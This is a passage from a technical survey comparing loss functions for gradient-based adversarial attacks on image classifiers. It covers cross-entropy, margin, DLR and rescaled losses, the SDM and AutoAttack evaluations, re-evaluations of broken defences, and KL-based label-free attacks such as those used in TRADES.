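and the attack that maximises it spends the whole budget on $\delta_2$. Robey and colleagues read this off a plot, but a short calculation confirms it. Using the full budget means $\delta_2 = \sqrt{0.64 - \delta_1^2}$. As $\delta_1$ grows from zero, the logarithm of the product inside the brackets changes at the rate $\tanh \delta_1 - \delta_1/\delta_2$. This rate is negative, because $\tanh \delta_1$ is smaller than $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ is below 1. The same holds in the other direction by symmetry, so the maximum is at $\delta_1 = 0$.

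| Perturbation | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 0, 0 | 0.55 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Best for cross-entropy: (0, 0.80) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | −0.20 | 1 |
| Best for the margin: (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | +0.13 | 3 |

Every point on the straight path to the cross-entropy attack's optimum still has the correct label, so checking the label at every step would not make the attack succeed here.

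The failure depends on the budget. The smallest perturbation that changes the label has length about 0.71, while an attack that only increases $\delta_2$ needs length 1 to change it. Neither objective can succeed with a budget below 0.71. Both succeed when the budget is above 1, because the highest cross-entropy is then greater than $\log 3$. Their results differ only for budgets between 0.71 and 1.

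Robey and colleagues built an attack on this principle, called BETA, which maximises the margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the best result. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD. At the network's best point in training, ten steps of BETA cut its accuracy to 43.64%, compared with 46.74% for ten steps of PGD. BETA runs nine searches per image, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. At the end of training, PGD was slightly stronger, cutting accuracy to 39.90% compared with 40.21% for BETA.

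### How often it happens to real attacks

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, call the failed cases "high-loss non-adversarial examples". They give a pair of images, much like A and B, from a ten-class classifier. In the first image, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the strongest wrong class 20.24%, with the rest spread over the other eight. The cross-entropy is 1.196 and the label is right. In the second, made from the same original, the correct class has 34.74% and one wrong class has 57.45%, so the label is wrong even though the cross-entropy is lower, at 1.057.

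PGD alone cannot reveal such a case, because its failure doesn't show that another attack would have worked. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for CIFAR-10 images on which PGD failed and another attack succeeded, using six networks trained to resist attacks. They give counts for three of the networks, ranging from 173 to 215 such images depending on the network and the other attack, and put the overall rate at 1.5% to 3%. On average, cross-entropy was 0.10 to 0.20 higher for PGD's failed images than for the other attack's successful ones.

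The higher loss means that PGD did better on its own objective than the attack that succeeded, so a weak search can't be the whole explanation. But the gap is an average, so some of these images may be ordinary search failures. The misses also go both ways. On another network, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 1.57% of images where PGD failed, while PGD succeeded on 1.84% where Carlini and Wagner's attack failed.

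### A staged objective

To address this problem, Liu and colleagues propose Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), which tries to maximise the probability margin, $p_m - p_y$. They argue that maximising it directly tends to get stuck at local maxima, so SDM splits the search into stages, each starting where the last one ended.

The first stage just lowers the probability of the correct class. With signed steps, this is the same as ordinary PGD on cross-entropy. Each later stage $n$ brings in the class with the $n$th-highest probability, $p_{\pi_n}$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the loss for an image that still has its correct label is

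$$L^{(n)} = \frac{p_m - p_y}{p_m - p_{\pi_n}}$$

In stage 2, the second-highest class is the strongest wrong class, so only the tiny constant is left in the denominator. The loss is then the probability margin times a huge number, which doesn't affect signed steps. From stage 3 on, the attack can also raise the loss by taking probability away from a weaker wrong class. For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.705 for cat, 0.260 for dog and 0.035 for truck, the stage 3 loss is −0.445/0.225 = −1.98. Moving 0.02 from truck to dog raises it to −1.60. Shifting probability this way counters the even split that made output A fail. After an error, the denominator changes so that the loss keeps pushing in the same direction.

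SDM uses five stages, which it repeats in longer runs. The later stages matter most when there are few steps. With ten steps in total, five stages of two steps each succeeded on an average of 67.2% of images, compared with 63.8% for two stages of five steps each. With 20 or more steps, the allocations that Liu and colleagues tried differed by less than a percentage point.

SDM succeeds more often than PGD, but the size of its lead depends on the defence. On four versions of a CIFAR-10 network, each trained with a different defence, the average success rate at a budget of 8/255 was 49.3% for PGD and 54.3% for SDM. Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose objective is a margin, reached 52.5%, so a simpler change of objective achieved more than half of SDM's gain. On the network trained on PGD examples, which is the standard defence, SDM led PGD by only 2.2 points.

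On six ImageNet networks, including several transformers, SDM's average lead over PGD was 1.7 points, even though a thousand classes give an attack far more opportunity to raise the loss without changing the label. The lead also shrinks as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, SDM falls slightly behind APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD with an adaptive step size, at budgets of 16/255 and above. That fits the linear example, where a large enough budget removes the conflict between raising the loss and changing the label.

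SDM's success rate was on average 0.25 points lower than that of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, but SDM used 15% to 20% of the computation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the split into cycles, stages and steps by trial and error, and that other networks may need a different split.

### When the loss is an average over many inputs

With two classes, the conflict can't arise on a single input, but it can when the objective is averaged over inputs. Suppose one universal perturbation gives each of 100 inputs a margin of −0.01, so the classifier gets all of them right. A second perturbation gives one input a margin of −10 and the other 99 a margin of 0.01, so the classifier gets those 99 wrong. An attack that maximises the average margin would choose the first perturbation, because its average is −0.01 and the second's is −0.09. Capping each margin at zero before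 averaging doesn't help, because the first average is still −0.01 and the second falls to −0.10.

Le and colleagues ask which losses always rank classifiers in the same order as their accuracy under the worst allowed attack, whatever the data, budget and classifiers. They use a Wasserstein budget, which usually limits an average of the perturbation sizes over the whole dataset, so an attacker can spend more on some inputs and less on others. The ordinary limit on each input is a special case. They prove that such a loss must have one value for every correct answer with a given label, and a value higher by a fixed amount for every wrong one. This is misclassification itself, up to scale and a shift for each label, and it gives PGD no gradient to follow. The result rules out both the margin and cross-entropy, even with two classes.

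Their second theorem shows that under cross-entropy, the margin or DLR, a classifier with near-zero accuracy under attack can have a lower worst-case loss than one with 100% accuracy. The proof uses classifiers constructed for the purpose, much like the 100 inputs above, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Le and colleagues also compared one existing CIFAR-10 network with eight others, looking for pairs that loss and accuracy rank in opposite orders. On the ordinary test set, they report one of the eight that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the first network, under all three versions of the budget they tried. For each of the eight pairs, they also found a disagreement on a single image, but they had selected those images to produce it. Real networks can therefore rank in opposite orders by loss and by accuracy, but eight comparisons with one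 network give little basis for estimating how often this happens.

Their own attack uses a surrogate loss only to search for misclassified inputs. It reduces the difference in logits between the correct class and each of the highest-scoring other classes until the label changes, then moves back toward the original input to find a misclassified input closer to it. A second step counts errors directly to divide a shared perturbation budget among the inputs. With one version of that budget, the attack lowered average accuracy on ten CIFAR-10 networks to 29.5%, compared with 33.6% for the best alternative search. The advantage disappears under the usual limit on each input, because there is no shared budget to divide. Under that limit, one network kept 58.5% accuracy against their attack and 55.5% against AutoAttack.

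### Consistency

Statisticians call a training loss consistent if driving its average toward the lowest possible value also drives the error rate toward its lowest possible value. Adversarial consistency is the same property when an attacker may first perturb each input within a budget. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proved that no convex margin loss has this property for every data distribution. A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. Convex margin losses include the two-class form of cross-entropy and most other losses in common use.

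The standard counterexample has two classes. All inputs lie in a ball whose radius equals the attack budget, and both labels are equally likely at every point. A classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time whatever the attacker does, and no classifier can do better. A second classifier gives a tiny positive score everywhere except at the exact centre, where its score is tiny and negative. The attacker can move any input to the centre or keep it away from there, so it can make every prediction wrong. Yet as the scores shrink toward zero, the worst-case convex loss approaches its minimum, because a score of zero minimizes the expected convex loss when both labels are equally likely.

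Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls this distribution atypical, based on a theorem from Frank (2024), *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. The theorem states that if the data have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker stays consistent under attack exactly when the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. There can be several best classifiers, provided that they differ only in regions where either label would do equally well. The ball does not meet this condition, because labelling everything positive and labelling everything negative are equally good, but many mixtures of the two are worse.

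Some losses avoid the problem for every distribution, but no convex loss does. One of Frank's examples is zero when the score favours the true label by at least a set amount, one when the score favours the wrong label, and linear in between.

For a fixed two-class classifier, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy also has the highest margin, so an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses the right perturbation. These theorems therefore don't show that cross-entropy attacks fail on two-class problems. In the ball example, training goes wrong because the average loss approaches its minimum while an attack can still make every prediction wrong.

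## How much does measured robustness depend on the loss?

On most networks trained to resist attacks, changing the loss changes the measured robust accuracy by a few percentage points. On some, it changes by 40 points or more. In one case, an attack with cross-entropy left 89.48% of inputs correctly classified, while an attack with another loss left none. Gaps that large must come from a failure of the search, usually because the gradient computed from the loss is unusable. Perturbations that raise the loss without changing the label can't account for these gaps, since Liu and colleagues found few such perturbations. All the attacks in this section compute a separate perturbation for each input.

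### How large logits spoil the gradient

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the true class a logit 20 higher than the wrong class. The wrong class then has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the cross-entropy gradient should weight the true logit by $-2 \times 10^{-9}$ and the wrong logit by $+2 \times 10^{-9}$.

Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, rounds the first of these weights to exactly 0. Just below 1, the numbers it can store are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1. The wrong class's weight stays above 0 because the format's numbers are much closer together near 0. The attack then tries only to raise the wrong logit.

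Taking the sign of the gradient doesn't fix this. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the wrong logit by 1 and the true logit by 3. The attack should darken the pixel, since brightening it widens the true logit's lead by 2. But the rounded gradient contains only the wrong logit's +1, so PGD brightens the pixel by a full step.

At still larger gaps, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Yu and colleagues put this threshold at a gap of about 103 in single precision and 17 in 16-bit arithmetic. It is about 87 on processors that treat the very smallest numbers as zero, which is consistent with the ballot classifier's zero gradient at a gap of 98.

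Croce and Hein compared losses on the CIFAR-10 network whose vanishing gradient they had restored by dividing its logits. When they didn't divide the logits, their attack with cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. With targeted DLR, the accuracy fell to 41.16%.

### When the gradient's size sets the step

PGD normally keeps only the gradient's sign or, under an $L_2$ budget, divides the gradient by its length. An attack that skips this normalisation takes tiny steps wherever the gradient is tiny.

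*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found this mistake in the evaluation of Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a defence published by Hu and colleagues in 2019. The defence tries to detect adversarial inputs. It rejects an input if random noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much, or if gradient descent needs too many steps to change the label. The original evaluation reported that PGD with a budget of 0.1 succeeded on 8.5% of inputs with cross-entropy and on over 32% with the margin loss.

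A gap that wide made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious, because the two losses usually differ by a few points or less. They read the code and found that its $L_\infty$ version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The length of the cross-entropy gradient can be $10^{-5}$ or less when the classifier is confident, and as large as 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. Without the sign, a step from a confident prediction can be 100,000 times shorter than a step near the boundary, and the attack may use up its steps close to where it began. The length of the margin's gradient usually varies by at most a factor of ten, so the same bug weakened the margin attack much less.

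The omission also affected the defence, which uses the number of steps as a stand-in for the distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the sign included. Hu and colleagues told them the omission was deliberate.

### Other re-evaluations from 2020

That defence was one of thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues selected from then-recent machine-learning conferences. They bypassed all thirteen, although most of the original papers already included attacks tailored to the defence. The results are now old, but several show how the loss interacts with the rest of an attack.

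One defence, Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, trains a network to place each image near a fixed target point for its class. The classifier outputs the class with the nearest point, and its logits are the negatives of the distances to these points. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing all the logits by a large constant lowered the accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with the distance to a wrong class's target point, which they minimised for each wrong class in turn. This lowered the accuracy to below 0.5%.

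Croce and Hein's extreme case is a network from the same defence, with 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0.00% under targeted DLR. A general-purpose loss thus did as well as the tailored one. The two cross-entropy results, 24% and 89.48%, differ widely even though the budgets were nearly equal, so the attack code or the particular network must have mattered too.

A second defence combines several networks using error-correcting codes. Its code applied a sigmoid, which squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, then a logarithm, then softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy added another logarithm. Together, these operations are numerically unstable, which weakened the attack. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a margin loss, the accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five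 random starts for each, brought it below 5%.

Sometimes changing something other than the loss made the attack stronger. Against an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with one another, Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy from 48% to 26% by tripling the step size. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 lowered it to 10%, and three repetitions lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack then reduced it to 0%.

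An attack on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, also kept cross-entropy as its loss. The network's output jumps whenever the set of nonzero values changes, so the gradient at any point is accurate only very close to that point. The attack smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations, and it cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

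### Counting an input as robust only if every attack fails

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own. In the same year Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, an automatic test that they proposed as a minimum for any new defence. It doesn't try to pick the right loss and instead runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with untargeted cross-entropy.** APGD starts with a step of twice the budget. It halves the step when the loss stops rising reliably and then continues from the best point found so far.
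- **APGD with targeted DLR.** This runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image.
- **FAB.** This looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
- **Square Attack.** This makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient at all.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose that a classifier gets 100 inputs right before any attack, and that an attack with cross-entropy and an attack with the margin each break 40 of them:

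| | Margin attack succeeds | Margin attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cross-entropy attack succeeds** | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| **Cross-entropy attack fails** | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Both attacks break the same 25 inputs, and each breaks 15 that the other doesn't, so together they break 55 and the robust accuracy is 45%. It would be 60% if both attacks broke the same 40 inputs, and 20% if they had none in common. Two losses with identical success rates can therefore be worth combining. An attacker needs only one success on each input, so it is fair to count an input as broken if either attack succeeds.

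Combining attacks sometimes gives a noticeably lower accuracy than using one alone. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD left 69.62% accuracy with cross-entropy and 29.73% with targeted DLR, and FAB left 29.10%. Combining these three with a fourth attack left 26.93%.

Croce and Hein also compared the losses with equal compute. Across 43 networks trained for $L_\infty$ budgets, APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with untargeted DLR. On networks trained for $L_2$ budgets, the loss made little difference. Gaps on individual networks could be much larger than the average gaps. On one network, cross-entropy left robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four attacks did. Targeted DLR was always within 12 points of the best, but it runs nine searches to cross-entropy's one.

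AutoAttack soon became the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a RobustBench leaderboard that lists the accuracy of more than 120 defended models under AutoAttack, each beside the best known figure. Researchers still use AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs it on 1,024 images per network and cites its fixed settings and diverse attacks.

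Adding an attack can only lower the measured robust accuracy, so the result is an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack. This bound can be loose. AutoAttack measured 18.50% robust accuracy on a network defended by k-Winners-Take-All, while Tramèr and colleagues used averaged gradients to reduce a network with the same defence to 0.16% at almost the same perturbation budget.

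### Rescaling the logits to reduce rounding error

AutoAttack is also slow, at roughly 4,900 steps per image, so researchers have kept looking for a single loss to replace it. One candidate is the rescaled cross-entropy of Yu and colleagues, which multiplies all the logits by $c = t/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the current gap between the two largest. The attack treats $\Delta$ as a constant when computing the gradient.

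While the input is still correctly classified, rescaling changes the weight on the difference between the top two logits from $1-p_y$ to $c(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true class's probability after rescaling. Yu and colleagues bound the relative error in this part of the gradient by

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{c\,(1-p)\,\left|\nabla_x (z_m - z_y)\right|}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the rounding limit of the number format, $2^{-23}$ in single precision. The best $t$ maximizes $c(1-p)$. If $t$ is too small, $c$ is small, and if $t$ is too large, $p$ gets too close to 1.

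With two classes, the rescaled gap is exactly $t$, so the weight is

$$c\,(1-p) = \frac{1}{\Delta} \cdot \frac{t}{1+e^{t}}$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $t = 1 + e^{-t}$, or about 1.28. For the classifier with a gap of 20, this raises the weight from $2 \times 10^{-9}$ to 0.014. With more classes, the best value depends on all the logits, so the attack recalculates it at every step. Once the label has changed, the weight keeps growing with $t$, and the attack uses the largest value that doesn't make the true class's probability round to zero.

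An earlier version of this loss, which two of the same researchers published in 2023 under the name MIFPE, fixed $t$ at 1. In the two-class case, that gives 97% of the largest possible weight, so the new derivation could add little. On 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an $L_\infty$ budget, the new version lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with the fixed one.

The gain over ordinary cross-entropy is larger. On the network with the vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein had tested, robust accuracy was 79.12% after 100 steps with cross-entropy and 40.12% after 100 steps with the new loss. The plain margin did just as well, with 40.07%. On the other 14 networks, the new loss lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points more than cross-entropy did.

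Rounding probably doesn't explain those smaller gains. The margin involves no exponentials and so avoids this rounding problem, yet the new loss beat it on all 14 networks, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Rescaling also concentrates the loss on the strongest wrong class near the boundary, and this effect may be more important. Suppose the top three logits are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Cross-entropy pushes the stronger wrong class only 1.1 times as hard as the weaker one. With $t = 1$, the logits become 10, 9 and 8, and the ratio rises to 2.7. This helps against the even split that can raise cross-entropy without changing the label. The experiments don't separate this effect from the reduction in rounding error.

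### Losses compared on the same networks

Xie and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 29 of the most robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, including several transformers. On every network, the probability margin left a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin. Its lead over the best of those three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points and was largest on ImageNet, where it averaged 1.22.

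This table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of four of the networks. The first five rows use the same 100-step PGD attack. The "mixed" network combines the outputs of more than one classifier.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-S | ImageNet, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.98 | 48.19 | 52.69 | 67.55 |
| DLR | 72.03 | 43.93 | 52.72 | 61.05 |
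| Logit margin | 71.94 | 43.90 | 51.94 | 59.79 |
| Probability margin | 71.76 | 43.66 | 50.38 | 59.20 |
| Cross-entropy, rescaled with $t = 1$ | 71.25 | 43.03 | 49.98 | 62.53 |
| Staged probability margin | 71.10 | 42.83 | 49.74 | 58.65 |
| AutoAttack | 71.10 | 42.68 | 49.65 | 58.31 |

Xie and colleagues left the rescaled cross-entropy out of their main comparison of losses and reported it in a separate table. Across the two sets of results, it is stronger than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The exception is the mixed ImageNet network, where it is 3.3 points worse, so the probability margin may still be the safer choice.

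Their full attack does better than either because it also changes the search. For the first 25 steps it only lowers the true class's probability, and for the remaining 75 it maximises the probability margin. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, this staging lowered accuracy by 0.66 points, while switching from the logit margin to the probability margin had lowered it by only 0.18.

The choice of loss mattered more on photographs from outside ImageNet. Xie and colleagues attacked five ImageNet networks on 10,000 images collected from the web. These images have no ImageNet labels, so the results give the percentage of predictions that each attack left unchanged, or one minus the fooling rate. For one transformer, 20.66% of predictions were unchanged under the attack with cross-entropy, 16.54% under the staged attack and 16.3% under AutoAttack. For the mixed network, the figures were 29.46%,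 17.4% and 16.64%.

### Where a single loss matches the ensemble

On all 29 leaderboard networks, the staged probability margin came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack. In a timing test on one ImageNet network, it took 718 seconds, compared with 22,328 for AutoAttack. The rescaled cross-entropy of Yu and colleagues also came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of their 15 CIFAR-10 networks. So for networks trained on adversarial examples in the usual way, one well-chosen loss now gives nearly the same measured robustness as AutoAttack.

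AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of these networks. Combining the staged probability margin with a multi-targeted APGD attack lowered accuracy on all 29 by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack did, in about a quarter of the time. A combination of 17 attacks lowered the accuracy of one mixed CIFAR-10 network to 67.07%, compared with 68.06% under AutoAttack, but improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.18 points on the other nine CIFAR-10 networks.

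The exceptions have different causes. In one, reported by Yu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method called MMA kept 47.05% accuracy under their loss but 39.76% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's results for another MMA network suggest why. Untargeted DLR left that network at 50.26% accuracy, but targeting nine classes in turn lowered it to 41.74%. A single untargeted search seems to settle on the wrong competing class too often, which a better-scaled gradient doesn't fix.

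On MNIST, the evaluation also needs an attack that doesn't rely on gradients. One network kept 86.59% accuracy against the rescaled cross-entropy but 82.93% against AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had found that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, alone lowered the accuracy of a network trained the same way to 83.07%.

A defence can also have gradients that mislead an attack whichever loss it uses. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a classifier that compares an image's features with a typical point for each class, and adjusts those points using the predictions of an ordinary classifier. A tiny change to the image can flip one of these predictions, which makes the points jump. Wang warns that a standard gradient attack would overstate the classifier's robustness, so he combines AutoAttack with attacks on several substitute models, including the ordinary classifier.

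### Other budgets and more steps

Even a fair comparison of losses usually covers only one perturbation budget and one number of steps. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks across many budgets. They gave every attack the same limit on the total number of forward and backward passes through the network, because an iteration of one attack can take several times as much computation as an iteration of another. They also kept the best adversarial example from each run, whereas many implementations return only the last one.

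For each attack they plot robust accuracy against the budget. A reference curve uses the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found for each input, which extends AutoAttack's worst-case rule from successes to distances. An attack's score on one network is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve up to that budget. Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.9 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 10 steps of brightness, so that $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 9. If the reference area is 3 and the attack's area is 4, the score is 5/6, or 0.83. An attack that matched the best known perturbation on every input would score 1.

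Cinà and colleagues found that only a few attacks outperformed the rest. They also found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. Their ranking compares complete attacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. But the errors and the differences between implementations are a reason to distrust any comparison of losses that uses separate code for each, and to prefer tests like those of Xie and colleagues, which change the loss and keep the search the same.

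The number of steps can matter far more than the loss. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the perturbation size fixed and varied the number of steps, which they call the budget. They tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier on top. After 10 steps of PGD, the transformer ViT-B/16 kept the right label on 60.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly. After 200 steps, it kept only 8.4%. Another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 points from the same increase in steps. Running 200 steps on every network took 41 GPU-hours instead of 2, so it would be useful to know in advance which results a longer attack will overturn.

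Huang and colleagues get that information from the short attack by recording how far it lowers the true class's lead over its strongest rival, where the lead is the margin with its sign reversed. Suppose the lead is 3.0 on the clean image, and the gradient there predicts that the best single step will lower it by 2.0. The actual step lowers it by 1.6, and ten steps of PGD lower it by 2.6. Dividing everything by the predicted drop gives three numbers:

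- the initial lead, $\lambda = 3.0/2.0 = 1.5$
- the shortfall of the single step, $\kappa = (2.0 - 1.6)/2.0 = 0.2$
- the drift, or extra drop from taking more steps, $\rho = (2.6 - 1.6)/2.0 = 0.5$

The remaining lead, in the same units, is

$$m = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho = 0.2$$

and the label is still correct because $m$ is positive. If 200 steps lowered the lead by 3.2, the drift would rise to 0.8 and $m$ would fall to −0.1, an error. Only the drift depends on the number of steps.

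Across the 42 networks, the share of images that survived 10 steps had essentially no rank correlation with the later loss of accuracy (−0.006), while the median drift after 10 steps had a correlation of 0.811 with that loss. Seventeen of the networks lost at least 20 points of accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. If an evaluator could retest only 11 networks, choosing those with the most drift would find 11 of the 17, while choosing by survival rate would find 5.

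Even 200 steps were too few for some images. In a smaller test on five networks, Huang and colleagues continued the attack to 500 steps on images that had survived 200. The longer attack broke 27.9% of those with both a large shortfall and a large drift.

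## What is measured when the output is compared with the clean output?

All the objectives so far require a label, either the true one or a target. An attack can instead compare the classifier's outputs for the perturbed and original inputs, and look for the perturbation that changes the output most. This requires no labels, but a large change in the output isn't necessarily an error, because some large changes make a correct answer more certain.

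### Four measures of change

Write $p$ for the probabilities that the classifier gives the clean input and $q$ for those it gives the perturbed input. The KL divergence between them depends on their order:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{j} p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{j} q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Both measures are zero when the two outputs are identical and positive otherwise. They compare the probabilities of all classes, not only that of the true class, as *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out.

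Two other measures compare the clean logits $z$ with the perturbed logits $z'$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sum_j (z'_j - z_j)^2, \qquad \cos(z, z') = \frac{\sum_j z_j z'_j}{\|z\|_2\,\|z'\|_2}$$

The squared error is zero when the logits have not changed. The cosine is 1 when one list of logits is a positive multiple of the other, and −1 when it is a negative multiple. An attack therefore minimises the cosine and maximises the squared error and the two KL divergences. When the cat photograph's logits move from 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 to 1.4, 1.6 and −1.0, its label changes to dog. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is then 0.16, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.17, the squared error is 0.72 and the cosine is 0.94.

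In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) used KL divergence to find perturbations from the classifier's output alone. Their method, virtual adversarial training, looks for the small perturbation that changes the output most, then trains the network so that this perturbation changes its output less.

TRADES, a defence that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed, applies the same idea to robustness. Its training loss adds a penalty to the cross-entropy on clean inputs:

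$$\mathrm{CE}(y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and stability. Finding the maximum requires an attack inside the training loop, usually ten steps of PGD with KL in place of cross-entropy. *SORA* (2026) still runs TRADES this way as a baseline, with $1/\lambda = 6$.

For universal perturbations, *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, minimises the average cosine between clean and perturbed logits. Its fooling rates are competitive with those of methods that use labels. Distances between logits are better known from training than from attacks. Adversarial logit pairing, an older defence, penalises the $L_2$ distance between the clean and perturbed logits, but it finds its perturbations with a loss that uses the true label.

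### Why the search needs a random start

At zero perturbation the two outputs are identical, so KL and the squared error are at their minimum and the cosine is at its maximum. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at such a point. PGD therefore needs a random start with these objectives, because it would have no direction to follow from the original input, however vulnerable the classifier is. Cross-entropy normally has a nonzero gradient at the original input, so a random start helps but isn't essential.

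The TRADES attack avoids a first gradient of zero by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the pixel values before it starts. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) moves a millionth of a unit in a random direction and computes the gradient there. The published pseudocode for the cosine attack, however, starts the perturbation at exactly zero. If it were implemented as written, the first gradient would be zero, so a working version must use a small nonzero start or rely on rounding error.

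The random start can also determine whether the attack raises or lowers the correct class's logit. Suppose the clean output is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the first class is correct, and the attack maximises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. The weights on the perturbed logits are then $q_j - p_j$. If the noise lowers the first probability to 0.599, the attack lowers that class's logit. If the noise raises it to 0.601, the attack raises the logit, which makes the correct class more probable. PGD takes a full step in both cases, even though the weights are tiny.

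The cosine to a label, by contrast, usually has a nonzero gradient at the original image. Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard (2023), in *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions*, minimise the cosine between the perturbed logits and the one-hot true label, which equals $z'_y / \|z'\|_2$. This loss has a preferred direction because lowering the true logit reduces it. Machiraju and colleagues note that the loss alone doesn't guarantee an error, so they push the cosine well below zero to make one more likely.

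### Small perturbations and the Fisher information

Near the original input, KL has no first-order term, so its second-order term determines how fast it grows. Expanding $\log q_k$ around the clean input gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx -\sum_k p_k\, \delta^{\top} \nabla_x \log p_k \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\, \delta^{\top} \left(\nabla_x^2 \log p_k\right) \delta$$

The first sum is zero because $p_k \nabla_x \log p_k = \nabla_x p_k$ and the probabilities always add up to one. For the same reason, the second can be rewritten using first derivatives only:

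$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F \delta, \qquad F = \sum_k p_k \left(\nabla_x \log p_k\right)\left(\nabla_x \log p_k\right)^{\top}$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information with respect to the input instead of the network's weights. Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence gives the same second-order term, so the two orders agree for very small perturbations.

The approximation is easier to read in terms of logits. If the perturbation changes the logits by $\Delta z_k$, then

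$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_k p_k\, \Delta z_k^2 - \left(\sum_k p_k\, \Delta z_k\right)^2\right]$$

For small logit changes, the KL is approximately half the variance of those changes, with each class weighted by its probability $p_k$. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance and leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the output (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), raising or lowering the first logit by 0.1 gives a KL of about 0.0012.

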